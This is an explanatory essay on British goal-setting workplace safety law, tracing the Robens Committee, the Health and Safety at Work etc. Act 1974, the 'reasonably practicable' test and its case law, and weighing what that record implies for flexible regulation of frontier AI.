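# Robens-style goal-setting regulation and the case for flexible risk duties on new technology

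## What is goal-setting regulation, and what is the British record said to show?

Goal-setting regulation states the result someone must achieve and lets them choose how to achieve it, whereas prescriptive regulation specifies the measures they must take or the limits they must meet. Britain has based most of its workplace safety law on goals since Parliament passed the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. Two years earlier, a committee led by Lord Robens, a former chairman of the National Coal Board, had advised replacing a mass of detailed rules with a few general duties. The person or organisation that must meet a duty, called the duty-holder, is usually whoever creates the risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has been the main regulator since 1975.

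Lawyers, former officials and HSE itself cite the half-century since then as evidence that a general duty can work for technology its drafters did not foresee. The same reasoning is now relevant to how governments should regulate AI.

### One hazard, two kinds of rule

The American rule on fan blades, which can take off a finger, is prescriptive. Under *General requirements for all machines* in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), a fan must have a guard if the edge of its blades is less than seven feet above the floor, and the openings in the guard may be no larger than half an inch. An inspector can check this with little more than a tape measure. The 1974 Act covers the same fan through a general duty on every employer to provide and maintain plant that is, "so far as is reasonably practicable, safe and without risks to health". It sets no height or opening size, so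 the employer has to work out who might reach the blades and then choose a remedy, such as a finer mesh, a higher mounting or another way of cooling the room.

The fixed number makes the American rule rigid. When a correspondent sent the US workplace regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, a picture of fans that already had cages over them, OSHA (1992) replied that the guards had to meet the half-inch limit and that its general industry standards contained no exemption. Employers have also needed help interpreting the rule. A directive of March 1972, which appears in OSHA's *Defining Acceptable Guarding of Fan Blades* (1978), records "numerous requests for clarification", mostly from employers with floor fans. Still, an American employer can find out fairly easily whether a fan is legal, whereas a British employer has to make a judgement and be ready to defend it. HSE's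 *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for its new staff, lists the need for judgement as a drawback of setting goals.

Most codes mix the two forms. The same page of American rules requires employers to protect machine operators by "one or more methods" of guarding and gives only examples of those methods, which is in effect goal-setting.

A law can also dictate how an organisation manages its risks without specifying the precautions. Operators under Britain's major-hazard regulations, known as COMAH, must write and maintain a major accident prevention policy, as Oil & Gas UK's *Control of Major Accidents* explains, and their safety reports must show that they have a system for managing safety. The 1974 Act requires something more modest of employers in general, who must write a safety policy, set out their arrangements for carrying it out and revise both when appropriate. Inspectors can read the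 documents these rules require, but the documents do not by themselves show whether a plant is safe.

Permissioning requires the operator to deal with the regulator before the work begins. In its mildest form, the operator only has to notify the regulator. HSE's *Permissioning and licensing* describes stronger forms, in which work may start or continue only once HSE has given its consent, issued a licence or accepted a safety case (a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use). Such controls apply to offshore oil and gas installations, explosives factories, asbestos stripping and chemical sites in COMAH's upper tier. The 1974 Act itself provides for them by allowing regulations to forbid an activity except under a licence or with an authority's consent. Permissioning is compatible with goal-setting because the operator can still choose the precautions,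 but has to persuade the regulator first.

### What "reasonably practicable" means

The British duty depends on the words "reasonably practicable", whose accepted meaning comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a death in a coal mine. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) reproduces a summary of the case. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. An owner who failed could escape civil liability only by proving that it had not been reasonably practicable to prevent the breach. The side of one road fell and killed a timberman, and the Coal Board lost the case. The defect was hidden, but more than half of the existing roads already had artificial supports, and the Board's officials had never considered whether to support this one.

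Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner is excused only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less cost should count. HSE quotes both judges in its guidance to inspectors and interprets "gross" as a deliberate bias towards safety.

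HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* turns this into a ratio. A duty-holder may leave a precaution out if

cost of the precaution ÷ benefit of the risk reduction > disproportion factor

In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the disproportion factor would be 1. HSE wants a higher factor, which increases as the possible consequences get worse. In a hypothetical example, a precaution costs £300,000 and prevents harm valued at £200,000. The ratio of cost to benefit is 1.5, so an ordinary analysis would reject the precaution. With a disproportion factor of 2, the employer would have to pay for it unless it cost more than £400,000.

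However, HSE has no formula for the factor. It believes the factor should rise with the risk, but acknowledges that there is no authoritative case law on this. HSE's guide for new staff gives deliberately extreme examples, and most decisions fall somewhere between them. In the guide, £1 million is obviously too much to spend to spare five workers bruised knees, but obviously not too much to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

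HSE disregards a firm's size and finances when applying the test, so a firm cannot plead that it is too poor to comply. Where several options pass the test, the firm must take the one, or the combination, that leaves the least risk. But HSE expects firms to consider only hazards that are a reasonably foreseeable cause of harm, and this limit matters a good deal for a technology whose hazards nobody has yet worked out.

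Risk specialists use the term ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", for the level of risk that remains once the duty-holder has taken every reasonably practicable precaution. The Act's phrase is "so far as is reasonably practicable", and HSE applies the same tests to both. HSE warns its new staff of the "uncomfortable thought" that people will sometimes come to harm even where the risk is ALARP.

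All this relies heavily on one case, Edwards. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality*, an article in a magazine for safety professionals, points out that Edwards was a personal-injury claim rather than a prosecution and predated the 1974 Act. HSE admits that the courts have given little other guidance.

In practice, hardly anyone does the calculation. HSE probably makes most of its judgements by comparing what a firm does with relevant good practice, meaning precautions that HSE already accepts as meeting the duty for a known type of risk. A scaffolder or a welder can look up what to do, but there may be nothing to look up for a new technology. HSE says the firm should then follow existing practice as far as it goes and weigh any further precautions from first principles. So the duty applies to a new technology from the start, when it gives the least guidance on what to do.

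### The argument from the British record

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Technology changes faster than anyone can write detailed rules for it.
2. A general duty applies to any technology from the first day of its use.
3. Britain did well under such a duty, including when new technologies arrived.
4. So frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) should come under a flexible duty.

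Different people argue for different steps in the case. On the first step, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues warn in *From Principles to Rules* (2024) that specific rules for AI can quickly go out of date and encourage box-ticking, though they grant that rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce.

The second step is HSE's own position that the law, because it sets goals, is applicable "regardless of the technology being used". HSE wrote this in a statement on AI, which HSE Network's *A look at the HSE's regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) dates to January 2026. An employer who introduces AI into a workplace must therefore assess any risks it poses to health and safety, including cyber security threats, and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable.

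This seems right as a reading of the Act, but it is narrower than step 4 needs. HSE is describing its role in workplaces, in the supply of workplace machinery and products, and in its existing work of protecting people and places. That role clearly covers a warehouse robot. A model that helps a stranger write malicious software at home is not a workplace risk in any ordinary sense, so anyone who wants a general duty for frontier AI is asking for a new law modelled on the 1974 Act. HSE acknowledges that much remains to be done even in workplaces. It wants to reach a point where AI risk is "no longer novel", as benchmarks develop, and its plans for 2026/27 include new guidance on how health and safety law applies to AI.

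Many writers endorse the third step. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in its article *Why health and safety at work law stands the test of time*, credits the ethos of the Act with helping to reduce deaths and injuries, and expects the Act's flexibility to carry it through the coming changes in the economy. David Ashton, a former deputy chief executive of HSE, calls the Act "mostly future-proof" in Safety Management's *How Robens super-charged the safety system*.

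Schuett and colleagues, who give the most careful version of the conclusion, want considerably more than a duty. They would start with high-level principles for frontier AI, but they want regulators and third parties to watch closely how developers comply, and governments to build up regulatory capacity urgently. They expect the regime to become more rule-based over time. Their stated assumptions include that the risks are poorly understood, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but have incentives that do not match the public interest, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. They say that anyone who disputes these assumptions may have reason to prefer more rules.

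### Coverage, control and cause

The third step sounds like one claim and is really three, each of which needs its own evidence.

Coverage means that the law applied to the new technology. Reading the statute is usually enough to check this, and a duty on every employer to protect all employees will nearly always apply. Control means that the risks were in fact kept down, which requires evidence such as measurements of exposure or counts of injuries, illnesses and deaths. The claim about cause is that the risks stayed down because the law set goals, and would have been less well controlled under another form of law. Supporting that claim requires ruling out other explanations, such as more inspectors, stronger unions or the decline of dangerous industries.

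Edwards itself shows that a legal duty can cover a risk without controlling it. The statutory duty applied to that roadway throughout, yet no official considered supporting it, and the duty had an effect only afterwards, in court. Admirers of the 1974 Act see the same gap. Lawrence Waterman, who chairs the British Safety Council's campaigns committee, told Safety Management that the framework is "incredibly robust" and that the regulatory system has been "starved of resources".

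The claim about cause is the hardest of the three to establish, and statements by people inside the system are weak evidence for it. HSE tells its new staff that Britain has one of the best occupational safety records in the world, and attributes this to its own philosophy of seeking continual improvement. But on the same page it lists as a fallacy the idea that ALARP obliges anyone to raise standards continually, and it treats deciding whether a risk is ALARP as separate from seeking improvement. If HSE is right about the cause, the record is due at least partly to the regulator's attitude, which another country might not reproduce by copying the wording of the Act.

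### Three regimes that all pass for flexible

The word "flexible" in step 4 has a similar problem, because people use it for regimes that would treat an AI developer very differently.

With a general duty alone, the operator decides that the risk is low enough and starts work. Inspectors may come later, and HSE can serve a notice that stops a dangerous activity, but only once it has learned of the activity and formed a view of it. The duty also has limits. In the rare case where a business could not exist without a particular hazardous design, HSE's guidance for inspectors accepts that, depending on the legal context, HSE could not reject the design. It could only ask how to make the design as safe as is reasonably practicable.

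Under a duty with permissioning, the operator must make its safety case before it starts, and the work cannot begin unless HSE is persuaded. The regulator needs costly expertise to tell a good safety case from a bad one, and the operator has to wait.

The third regime adds stop rules or bans to the duty. A stop rule requires the operator to suspend the activity when a measurement reaches a set threshold, whatever the operator's own assessment of the risk. Britain applied one to earthquakes at shale gas wells. A ban prohibits an activity or material altogether. These measures are prescriptive and can go out of date, as the half-inch gap can, so a regime that relies on them gives up some of the advantage claimed in step 1. But the decision to stop no longer depends on the judgement of someone who loses money by stopping.

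A good record under one of these regimes is weak evidence for another. If British chemical plants have been safe under a duty with permissioning, their record supports that combination more than it supports a duty alone. HSE itself distinguishes between these regimes. It says that regulations under the Act set goals "wherever possible", with two exceptions. For some activities and substances with the potential for higher risk, the law sets specific requirements. And some activities of societal concern, which could put people at high risk if badly managed, may go ahead only with HSE's consent. HSE's grounds for permissioning include the risk of multiple deaths from a single chain of events and of widespread, significant harm to human health. Someone who thinks frontier AI could do damage on that scale, and who wants to follow British practice, should ask for at least permissioning.

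## Why did the Robens Committee turn against detailed rules?

Barbara Castle, the Labour employment secretary, appointed the Committee on Safety and Health at Work in May 1970, when about 1,000 people died and half a million were injured at work in Britain every year. Parliament had built up workplace safety law over more than a century, usually one problem at a time and often after a disaster. Castle asked Lord Robens and six colleagues, who included an industrialist, a trade unionist and a law professor, to review all of it. In their 1972 report, *Safety and Health at Work*, they concluded that Britain had "too much law" (reproduced in Payne, 2018, *Questions on Notice from EESBC's public hearing*).

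The committee's two main arguments were that nobody could keep detailed rules up to date with technology, and that such rules made people apathetic about safety by encouraging them to leave it to the state. The second argument was much more controversial.

### A body of law nobody could keep up to date

The committee counted nine groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of regulations under them. In England alone, five government departments and seven inspectorates administered this law, with help from local authorities. Even so, about five million people worked in places that no safety statute covered, including schools, hospitals and airports.

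Many of the rules dealt with work that had nearly vanished. They included regulations on making felt hats (1902), cutting files by hand (1903) and a lead-making process that nobody used any more (1921). The regulations for chemical works dated from 1922, long before the modern petrochemical plant. Most people agreed that the old laws on explosives and petroleum should extend to substances at least as dangerous, such as ammonium nitrate and liquefied petroleum gas. But a working party of officials had been discussing how to control them since 1968 and, as far as the committee knew, had reached no firm conclusions.

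New regulations under the two main Acts, which covered factories, offices and shops, took an average of five years to get from first draft to law. One set took fifteen years, which the committee called "manifestly absurd". Officials had to publish a draft and hold a public inquiry if it met a "general objection", so they consulted repeatedly to avoid an inquiry. With technology changing ever faster, the committee thought keeping such a body of law up to date was "an endless and increasingly hopeless task".

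Rules tied to particular premises and substances could also leave officials unsure which applied. At Dudgeons Wharf, where workers were to demolish tanks that had held myrcene oil, the fire brigade thought the site might legally be a factory. The factory inspector could not tell whether factory law or construction regulations applied, and asked his superior. They still had no answer two weeks later, when there was an explosion at the site. The committee complained that officials had to work out which law applied when they urgently needed to know who understood the hazard, though it did not claim that this confusion had caused the explosion.

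The committee wanted the law to set goals and leave methods to documents that were easier to change. It pointed to the Asbestos Regulations of 1969, which required employers to keep workers from dangerous exposure to dust. A separate note from the Factory Inspectorate gave the figures that inspectors would apply. The committee accepted that imprecise law creates uncertainty, and thought this combination was the best way to deal with it. It said ministers should make a regulation only after considering a non-statutory code of practice and finding it inadequate. The choice would depend partly on whether the problem and the precautions could be described precisely, and whether either was likely to change.

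### Apathy and self-regulation

The committee also held that "the most important single reason for accidents at work is apathy". Most people never see a serious accident, so experience does not teach them to be careful. The committee thought detailed rules made this apathy worse because people came to think of safety as something that outside inspectors imposed.

The committee also said that most of the rules were aimed at the wrong things. They dealt with physical conditions such as machine guards and lighting, whereas about four-fifths of the accidents reported under the Factories Act came from handling materials, falling, striking against objects, falling objects and the misuse of hand tools. The committee had heard that perhaps only one in six of these "common accidents" involved a breach of a specific regulation. (Later writers sometimes apply this figure to all reported accidents, but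 the committee did not.) In 1966 factory inspectors watched 140 construction sites for six months and found clear breaches behind 50 of the 270 reportable accidents, or 19%. The inspectors thought more regulations would not have helped, because most of the accidents came from working habits, untidy sites and human error.

This is good evidence that the rules did not address most accidents, but it does not show that the rules were failing. If guards work, badly guarded machines will hurt few people, and most of the remaining accidents will be ones that no rule covers. The Chief Inspector of Factories had written in 1969 that physical safeguards were preventing a very large number of accidents. The evidence also does not establish that apathy caused the remaining accidents. The committee offered no measure of apathy and relied on its conviction after two years of work.

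The committee's remedy was "a more effectively self-regulating system". By this it mainly meant that each firm should manage safety as it managed production, with a director responsible for it and supervisors accountable for what happened on their shifts, rather than that an industry should police itself. It wanted the law to require every employer to consult its workers, and all but the smallest to have a written safety policy. Trade bodies and other independent organisations would write many of the codes.

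The committee kept a good deal of state control. It proposed a new Act containing general duties, regulations where codes were not enough, and a single inspectorate formed from most of the existing ones. Inspectors could order improvements or stop dangerous work without first going to court, and could rely on approved codes when they did so. Fines would rise considerably, but prosecutors would pursue only "flagrant, wilful or reckless" offences that had caused or could have caused serious injury. The committee denied that it wanted "a slacker approach". It hoped that if industry handled more of its own problems, officials could concentrate on the serious ones.

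### Had safety stopped improving?

Much of the urgency behind the case for a complete overhaul came from the suggestion that safety had reached "some sort of plateau". By the committee's figures, factory deaths had fallen from an average of 17.5 a year per 100,000 workers in the first decade of the twentieth century to 4.5 in 1961–1970. But the committee could see no clear trend in the annual number of deaths during the 1960s, and reported accidents of all kinds had risen in the first half of that decade.

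That is weak evidence of a plateau. Averages for whole decades cannot show whether progress stopped within the last one, and a trend that is unclear over ten years is not necessarily flat. The count of reported accidents was even weaker evidence. The historian Sirrs, in *Accidents and Apathy*, describes government surveys from the early 1960s which found that employers failed to report about 40% of reportable factory accidents, and half of those in smaller factories. Reported accidents rose by almost a third in 1964, and Sirrs lists better reporting and rising production among the reasons. The committee acknowledged that the statistics were poor and only asked whether there was a plateau, but it ended the same chapter by stating without qualification that there were "severe practical limits" to what outside regulation could achieve.

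The committee's report also contains evidence that regulation could work. Workers often lost fingers or hands in power presses. After the Power Presses Regulations of 1965, reported accidents at the machines they covered fell from 503 in 1964 to 159 in 1971. The committee considered this strong evidence that the regulations had worked, though it could not prove it. The starting figure may be too high, since 1964 was a bad year for reported accidents generally, but even if it was inflated by a third, accidents fell by more than half. Presses were familiar machines with a well-understood danger, so the committee's own test would favour a regulation for them.

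The record of voluntary effort was mixed. Governments had encouraged firms for decades to set up joint safety committees of managers and workers, but Sirrs reports that the number in the largest firms fell between 1956 and 1964. In 1966 the government threatened to make such committees compulsory, and within three years the number in factories rose from 5,826 to more than 9,000. Firms organised themselves much faster under the threat of a law. The Robens Committee knew about this growth, but still preferred a general duty to consult over a specific requirement to have a safety committee.

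### How far officials shaped the report

Sirrs found from the committee's papers that many of its conclusions came from the civil service. The Department of Employment, which sponsored the inquiry, had been working on new legislation since 1967. It supplied the committee's secretariat and its early briefing papers, one of which listed the overlapping statutes and agencies that the committee later criticised. Six months into the inquiry, the secretariat passed on the Factory Inspectorate's view that a mass of detailed law might discourage self-help by industry, which became a central claim of the report. According to Sirrs, the committee never seriously questioned the inspectorate's belief that more prosecution would bring diminishing returns. By January 1971 the committee had already settled on a comprehensive new Act and on the limits of legislation.

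In his book *Human Engineering*, published in 1970 just as the inquiry was starting, Robens was already predicting that the need for inspectors and enforcement would "virtually disappear" once managers saw safety as part of efficiency.

David Ashton, the former HSE official, is more favourable to the committee. In *Why Robens?* (2022), he stresses how widely it gathered evidence, with submissions from 183 organisations and individuals and visits to four other countries. But he too concludes that the government had already decided on radical change and knew broadly what it wanted. The inspectors may still have been right, since they knew the factories better than anyone. But the committee was largely repeating their opinion, so its agreement adds little independent support.

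### What the critics said

The Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represented most unions, rejected the central idea before the committee reported. In written evidence that Ashton quotes, it opposed replacing specific requirements with a general duty of care and warned that "safety standards would suffer" if inspectors could prosecute only for breaches of general duties. Its witness, C. R. Dale, told the committee that general requirements were harder to enforce.

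The committee's design partly answers this, because inspectors would also have regulations, approved codes and the new notices. But when a hazard is too new to be covered by a regulation or code, the inspector can rely only on the general duty, which is the situation the TUC feared. The TUC later joined the employers' body, the Confederation of British Industry (CBI), in urging ministers to legislate quickly. Both thought the proposals were better than the existing system but disagreed with parts of the report, including what it said about the form of new regulations.

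There was also a dispute about whether the old rules had ever been enforced well enough to judge them. W. H. Thompson, a solicitor whom some 10,000 injured workers consulted each year, told the committee that the Factories Act was not enforced. In 1970 factory inspectors made 300,000 visits and prosecuted fewer than 3,000 offences, and the average fine was £40. The TUC pointed out that convictions for fire offences had increased fivefold in 1969, after a fatal fire in Glasgow, and argued that inspectors should not wait for an accident before prosecuting.

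If Thompson was right, the detailed rules the committee examined had been weakly enforced, so it could not easily tell whether the rules or the enforcement was to blame. The committee replied that courts punish past events and do little to cure their causes, and that inspectors could never watch hundreds of thousands of workplaces. John Plumbe, then the Chief Inspector of Factories, compared putting a permanent inspector in every works to making every fifth car on the road a police car. This is a good argument against trying to enforce every rule everywhere, but the TUC had asked only for more inspectors and higher fines. The committee agreed about the fines and made no recommendation on the size of the inspectorate.

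Many critics took the word "apathy" as a way of blaming workers for their own injuries. Patrick Kinnersly attacked it in *The Hazards of Work* (1973), and Sirrs places two other works of that year in the same tradition, *Safety or Profit* by Theo Nichols and Pete Armstrong and an article by Anthony Woolf subtitled "The Wrong Approach". The obvious rival explanation for injuries is pressure to keep production going. A worker who clears a jam without stopping the machine may understand the danger but expect trouble if output falls. A safety poster will not do much for that worker, but a slower line or a strict rule about stopping the machine might.

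In its defence, the committee put management first, writing that employers "must first look to their own attitudes" and criticising managers who cared only about production. (Robens was harsher in his own book, where he wrote that an injured man was very often responsible for his own tragedy.) Others also saw apathy. Hansard (1973) records an MP telling the Commons that much of the report's analysis, including widespread apathy, had long been accepted. But saying that managers neglect safety because they are busy with production concedes much of what the critics believed. The problem is then what managers have reason to care about, which "apathy" describes poorly.

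The same disagreement arose over the committee's claim that employers and workers have a greater "natural identity of interest" in safety than in most other matters. Kinnersly called this "a dangerous myth". The claim is only a comparison, and the two sides plausibly do agree more about avoiding injuries than about wages. But the committee also said there was no legitimate scope for bargaining over safety, which is much harder to defend when precautions cost money or slow the work. In its chapter on industry bodies, the committee itself acknowledged that fear of losing a competitive advantage could hold firms back. Steve Tombs and David Whyte later argued that a system built on cooperation breaks down when one partner stops doing its part, for example when budget cuts leave the regulator unable to enforce the law.

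Many people objected to Robens himself. He was chairman of the National Coal Board in 1966, when a colliery spoil tip slid onto the Welsh village of Aberfan and killed 144 people. Ashton recounts that he was slow to go there and wrongly blamed "natural unknown springs" under the tip, although evidence emerged that the springs were common knowledge. The official inquiry strongly criticised him and the Board, particularly for taking so long to admit liability. Iain McLean, who studied the Aberfan papers, called Robens's appointment to lead a safety review "beyond satire". But Victor Feather, the head of the TUC, had suggested him, and the committee's secretary credited the intellectual work to its vice-chairman, the law professor John Wood.

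Aberfan is relevant to the report's arguments, although Robens's conduct does not refute them. The committee cited the disaster as an example of Parliament legislating only after the event, since new law on tips followed in 1969. A general duty could have covered the tip beforehand. But such a duty leaves the first judgement about a risk with the organisation best placed to know about it, and at Aberfan that organisation failed to deal with the danger.

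### The argument from new technology on its own

The committee's most important argument for later technologies is that detailed rules cannot keep up and a general duty can fill the gap, which admirers of the 1974 Act still argue. This argument does not depend on apathy, since rules about felt hats would have been useless to a chemical plant whether its staff were apathetic, devoted to safety or cutting corners for profit. The committee based its separate argument about apathy largely on falls, lifting and hand tools, which are long-standing hazards. It based the one about technology on newer hazards, citing the rapid growth in new toxic chemicals and the storage of flammable and explosive materials on a scale "undreamed of even a decade ago".

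The evidence that rules cannot keep up is weaker than it looks. The committee itself attributed much of the delay in making them to the consultation procedure and to departments that could move only as fast as the slowest of them. It proposed simplifying the procedure and creating a single authority, and both reforms would have made detailed rules quicker to produce. The five-year average is therefore stronger evidence against the way Britain made rules in the 1960s than against detailed rules in general. Codes also take time, and nobody can write a useful code without first understanding the hazard.

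The apathy argument does matter in deciding how far to trust a firm in the meantime. If firms are merely inattentive, then advice, a written policy and occasional prompting from an inspector may be enough. If they gain by taking risks, the same gap calls for closer inspection, or for permission before the work starts. One can accept everything the committee wrote about technology and still think it was wrong to make so little use of prosecution.

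The committee combined a general duty with specific controls for the most dangerous new technologies. According to Ashton, it wanted manufacturers to test new substances for toxicity before selling them for industrial use, and to give the new authority basic information about them. It also wanted central control of explosive and flammable substances, with licences for some of them and a special unit of inspectors for major hazards.

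## How does the 1974 Act turn a general duty into enforceable law?

The general duties in sections 2 to 7 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* mostly restate a duty of care that judges had already developed in compensation cases. The Act made that duty part of criminal law, as former HSE staff explain in Myers's *Reflections on Robens* (2022). An employer can therefore commit an offence before anyone is harmed, whereas a compensation claim requires a victim. Section 47 prevents an injured person from suing for a breach of the general duties, but they can still sue for negligence.

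### Who owes a duty to whom

Section 2 requires employers to protect the health, safety and welfare of everyone they employ while at work, so far as is reasonably practicable. It also mentions matters such as plant, systems of work, substances, training and supervision, but in terms general enough to apply to almost any technology.

Section 3 requires employers to run their businesses so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, they do not expose people other than their employees, such as neighbours, visitors and other firms' workers, to risks. Tasmania copied much of the British approach in 1977 but left this duty out. Gunningham, in *The Industrial Safety Health and Welfare Act 1977*, pointed out that the state's new general duties could not make a builder move a crane that was about to collapse onto a public road.

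Section 3 is so broad that officials have had to decide where to apply it. Myers lists deaths in custody, clinical judgements and natural features such as cliffs among the subjects HSE has found difficult. In 1975 the employment secretary, Michael Foot, wrote a letter setting out where HSE should and should not concentrate its efforts. The Act does not exempt ordinary road traffic, but HSE's policy is to leave it mainly to the police.

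Section 6 covers only articles and substances for use at work. Those who design, make, import or supply them must test them and give users safety information. Designers and manufacturers must also do any research necessary to discover risks. This is important for a new product because the buyer may have no way to find out what is wrong with it. Detailed rules on testing chemicals came later, largely from European directives.

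Under section 37, a director or manager also commits an offence if the company commits one with that person's consent or connivance, or through their neglect.

The Act also gave workers a larger role in workplace safety than the Robens Committee had proposed. The committee wanted a general duty to consult, with a code of practice to explain how. Regulations made in 1977 instead gave recognised trade unions a right to appoint safety representatives, who can investigate hazards, inspect the workplace, see relevant documents and take paid time off for this work. If two representatives ask for a safety committee, the employer must set one up. Regulations for workplaces without unions followed only in 1996. A representative cannot order work to stop, but an employer may find it hard to ignore a hazard that a representative has raised.

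### Regulations, codes and notices

Section 15 allows ministers to add regulations without going back to Parliament for a new Act. Gunningham thought this kind of power wide enough to deal with "the dangers of any new technology". Until 2009 ministers usually acted on proposals from the Health and Safety Commission, a body with seats for employers and unions that sat above HSE. (The two then merged.)

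Regulations still took a long time. New ones on lead came in 1980, on asbestos in 1987 and on hazardous substances in general in 1988. The last came fourteen years after the Act, though not all of that time was spent on drafting. Myers attributes some of the delay to the need for agreement between employers and unions. The general duties applied in the meantime.

Today HSE proposes a new legal requirement only if it concludes that guidance, a voluntary industry code or a British Standard could not protect people adequately.

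Section 16 allows the regulator to issue or approve codes of practice, and section 17 gives these Approved Codes their effect in criminal trials. Departing from a code is not itself an offence. But if the prosecution shows that the accused departed from a relevant part of the code, the court must treat that point as proved unless the accused complied with the law in some other way. Suppose a code recommends a fixed guard for a saw, and a firm instead fits a sensor that stops the blade when a hand comes near. To defend its choice, the firm must satisfy the court that the sensor does what the law requires.

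The committee hoped that codes would often replace regulations. Myers reports that the regulator instead mostly issued codes to support regulations, and over time came to prefer ordinary guidance, which it could write and amend faster. But ordinary guidance lacks the legal effect that section 17 gives an Approved Code.

Inspectors can also act without going to court. An improvement notice under section 21 orders someone who is breaking the law to fix the breach by a set date. A prohibition notice under section 22 stops an activity that carries a risk of serious personal injury, or prevents it from starting, and the inspector does not have to identify a breach first. The recipient can appeal to a tribunal, but ignoring a notice is a crime.

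Before 1974, inspectors needed a court order to stop dangerous work, and they obtained only a handful a year. The number of notices issued under the Act later grew into the thousands. Few recipients appealed and few appeals succeeded, which suggests inspectors were choosing their cases well. These figures do not show how many injuries the notices prevented.

### Who has to prove what

A prosecutor would struggle to prove that a firm could reasonably have done more, because the firm knows its own process best. Section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* therefore requires the accused to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than they did. In 1968 a majority of the House of Lords had already interpreted similar words in the Factories Act this way. When an MP asked in 1975 for the burden to move to the prosecution, the minister, Harold Walker, refused because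 defendants would already have considered what was practicable as part of their duty (Hansard, *Health and safety breaches proof*).

The Court of Appeal later held that section 40's reverse burden of proof was fair to defendants. Lord Justice Tuckey noted that the authorities may not know what steps a firm has taken, especially where a case involves "state of the art technology". The law firm CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden* quotes him as saying that the defendant is "the only person who really knows". Section 40 therefore puts the burden for a new technology on the party that has the information.

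The courts have also left the prosecution with fairly little to prove. Inspectors found the bacteria that cause legionnaires' disease in cooling towers at London's Science Museum. Nobody had caught the disease, and the museum's trustees argued that the prosecution had to prove actual danger to the public. The Court of Appeal upheld their conviction in 1993, ruling that "risk" in section 3 means the possibility of danger. XpertHR's *Risk involves no actual danger* reports that the court thought the trustees' reading would cause the "substantial emasculation" of a central part of the Act.

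*R v Chargot* (2008) concerned the death of Shaun Riley, a worker whose dumper truck tipped over and buried him under its load of soil. CMS's *R v Chargot* reports that there were no witnesses and that investigators never established the precise cause. A jury still convicted his employer, the principal contractor and a director, and the House of Lords upheld the convictions. Under sections 2 and 3, the prosecution had to prove only that the employer had not achieved the safe result the Act requires. LCCSA's *R v Chargot Ltd* (2008), a note by a London solicitors' association, explains that the prosecution did not have to identify a particular mistake, provided that the defendants had fair notice of the case against them. If Parliament had required proof of a specific failure, accidents with complicated or unfamiliar causes would have been the hardest to prosecute.

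However, Lord Hope said in the same case that the Act is concerned with material risks that "any reasonable person would appreciate and take steps to guard against". A hazard that nobody could yet have recognised would probably fall outside the offence. Foreseeability also affects the defence. CMS's *Health and Safety at Work Act* describes an earlier case in which the Court of Appeal treated it as relevant to how likely a risk was to materialise, and so to how much the employer should have done about it. So the duty can apply to a new machine on its first day without making the employer answerable for every fault discovered later.

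The European Commission challenged the words "so far as is reasonably practicable", arguing that they gave employers less responsibility than a 1989 directive required. The European Court of Justice (2007) dismissed the case. It held that the directive did not require employers to be liable without fault, according to New Law Journal's *Health and Safety* (2007), and that the Commission had not shown how the British wording fell short. The judgment established that the wording was lawful, but this does not show that it protects workers well.

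### A calculation that can tighten the duty, or fail

Under the Edwards test, an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. The duty can therefore become stricter as knowledge improves.

A firm is considering a safeguard that costs £2 million, lasts 25 years and would completely prevent an accident that kills 20 people. It values each death averted at £2 million. Ignoring any discount for future years, the benefit is

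annual chance of the accident × 25 years × 20 deaths × £2 million

or £1 billion multiplied by the annual chance.

| Annual chance of the accident | Benefit over 25 years | Cost ÷ benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | £1,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | £100,000 | 20 |
| 1 in 1,000 | £1 million | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | £10 million | 0.2 |

Suppose engineers put the chance at 1 in 10,000. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the firm would have to spend no more than £1 million, so it can leave the safeguard out. Then a near miss at a similar plant leads the engineers to revise the estimate to 1 in 1,000. Even with a factor of only 3, the firm would now have to spend up to £3 million, so it must install the safeguard. The duty has tightened without a change in the law, and reassuring evidence could loosen it in the same way. A rule specifying the plant's equipment would have stayed the same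 until someone rewrote it.

Now suppose the process is so new that experts can say only that the chance lies somewhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 100. The safeguard might cost 2,000 times what it is worth, or it might be worth five times what it costs, so the firm cannot use the calculation to decide whether to install it. Raising the disproportion factor from 3 to 10 hardly helps, because it moves the break-even point from 1 in 1,500 to 1 in 5,000, and both are well inside the range.

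Section 40 would help a prosecutor here, because a firm that cannot estimate the risk will struggle to prove that a precaution was not worth taking. But the prosecutor must first establish a material risk, and any trial is likely to come long after the firm has made its decision.

### How good practice fills the gap

Most firms avoid this problem by following relevant good practice, which the courts also take into account in negligence cases. Mr Justice Swanwick held in 1968 that an employer may follow a recognised practice that others have used for a substantial period without mishap, unless common sense or newer knowledge shows that it is clearly bad. The employer must keep reasonably up to date, and an employer who knows more than average about a risk may have to do more about it.

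*Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited* (2011) shows how this works when knowledge is changing. Mrs Baker worked in a Nottinghamshire knitting factory, where for 18 years the noise averaged 85 decibels or slightly more over an eight-hour day. It damaged her hearing a little. A 1972 government code of practice set the limit at 90 decibels, and her employer stayed below it. She sued for negligence and for breach of the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to keep workplaces safe "so far as is reasonably practicable".

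Lord Mance, who gave the leading judgment in the UK Supreme Court, found that nobody had thought of noise when Parliament enacted the 1961 provision. The court still held that the provision could cover noise, because ideas about what makes a workplace safe develop over time. The ruling is good evidence that a general duty can reach hazards its drafters did not foresee.

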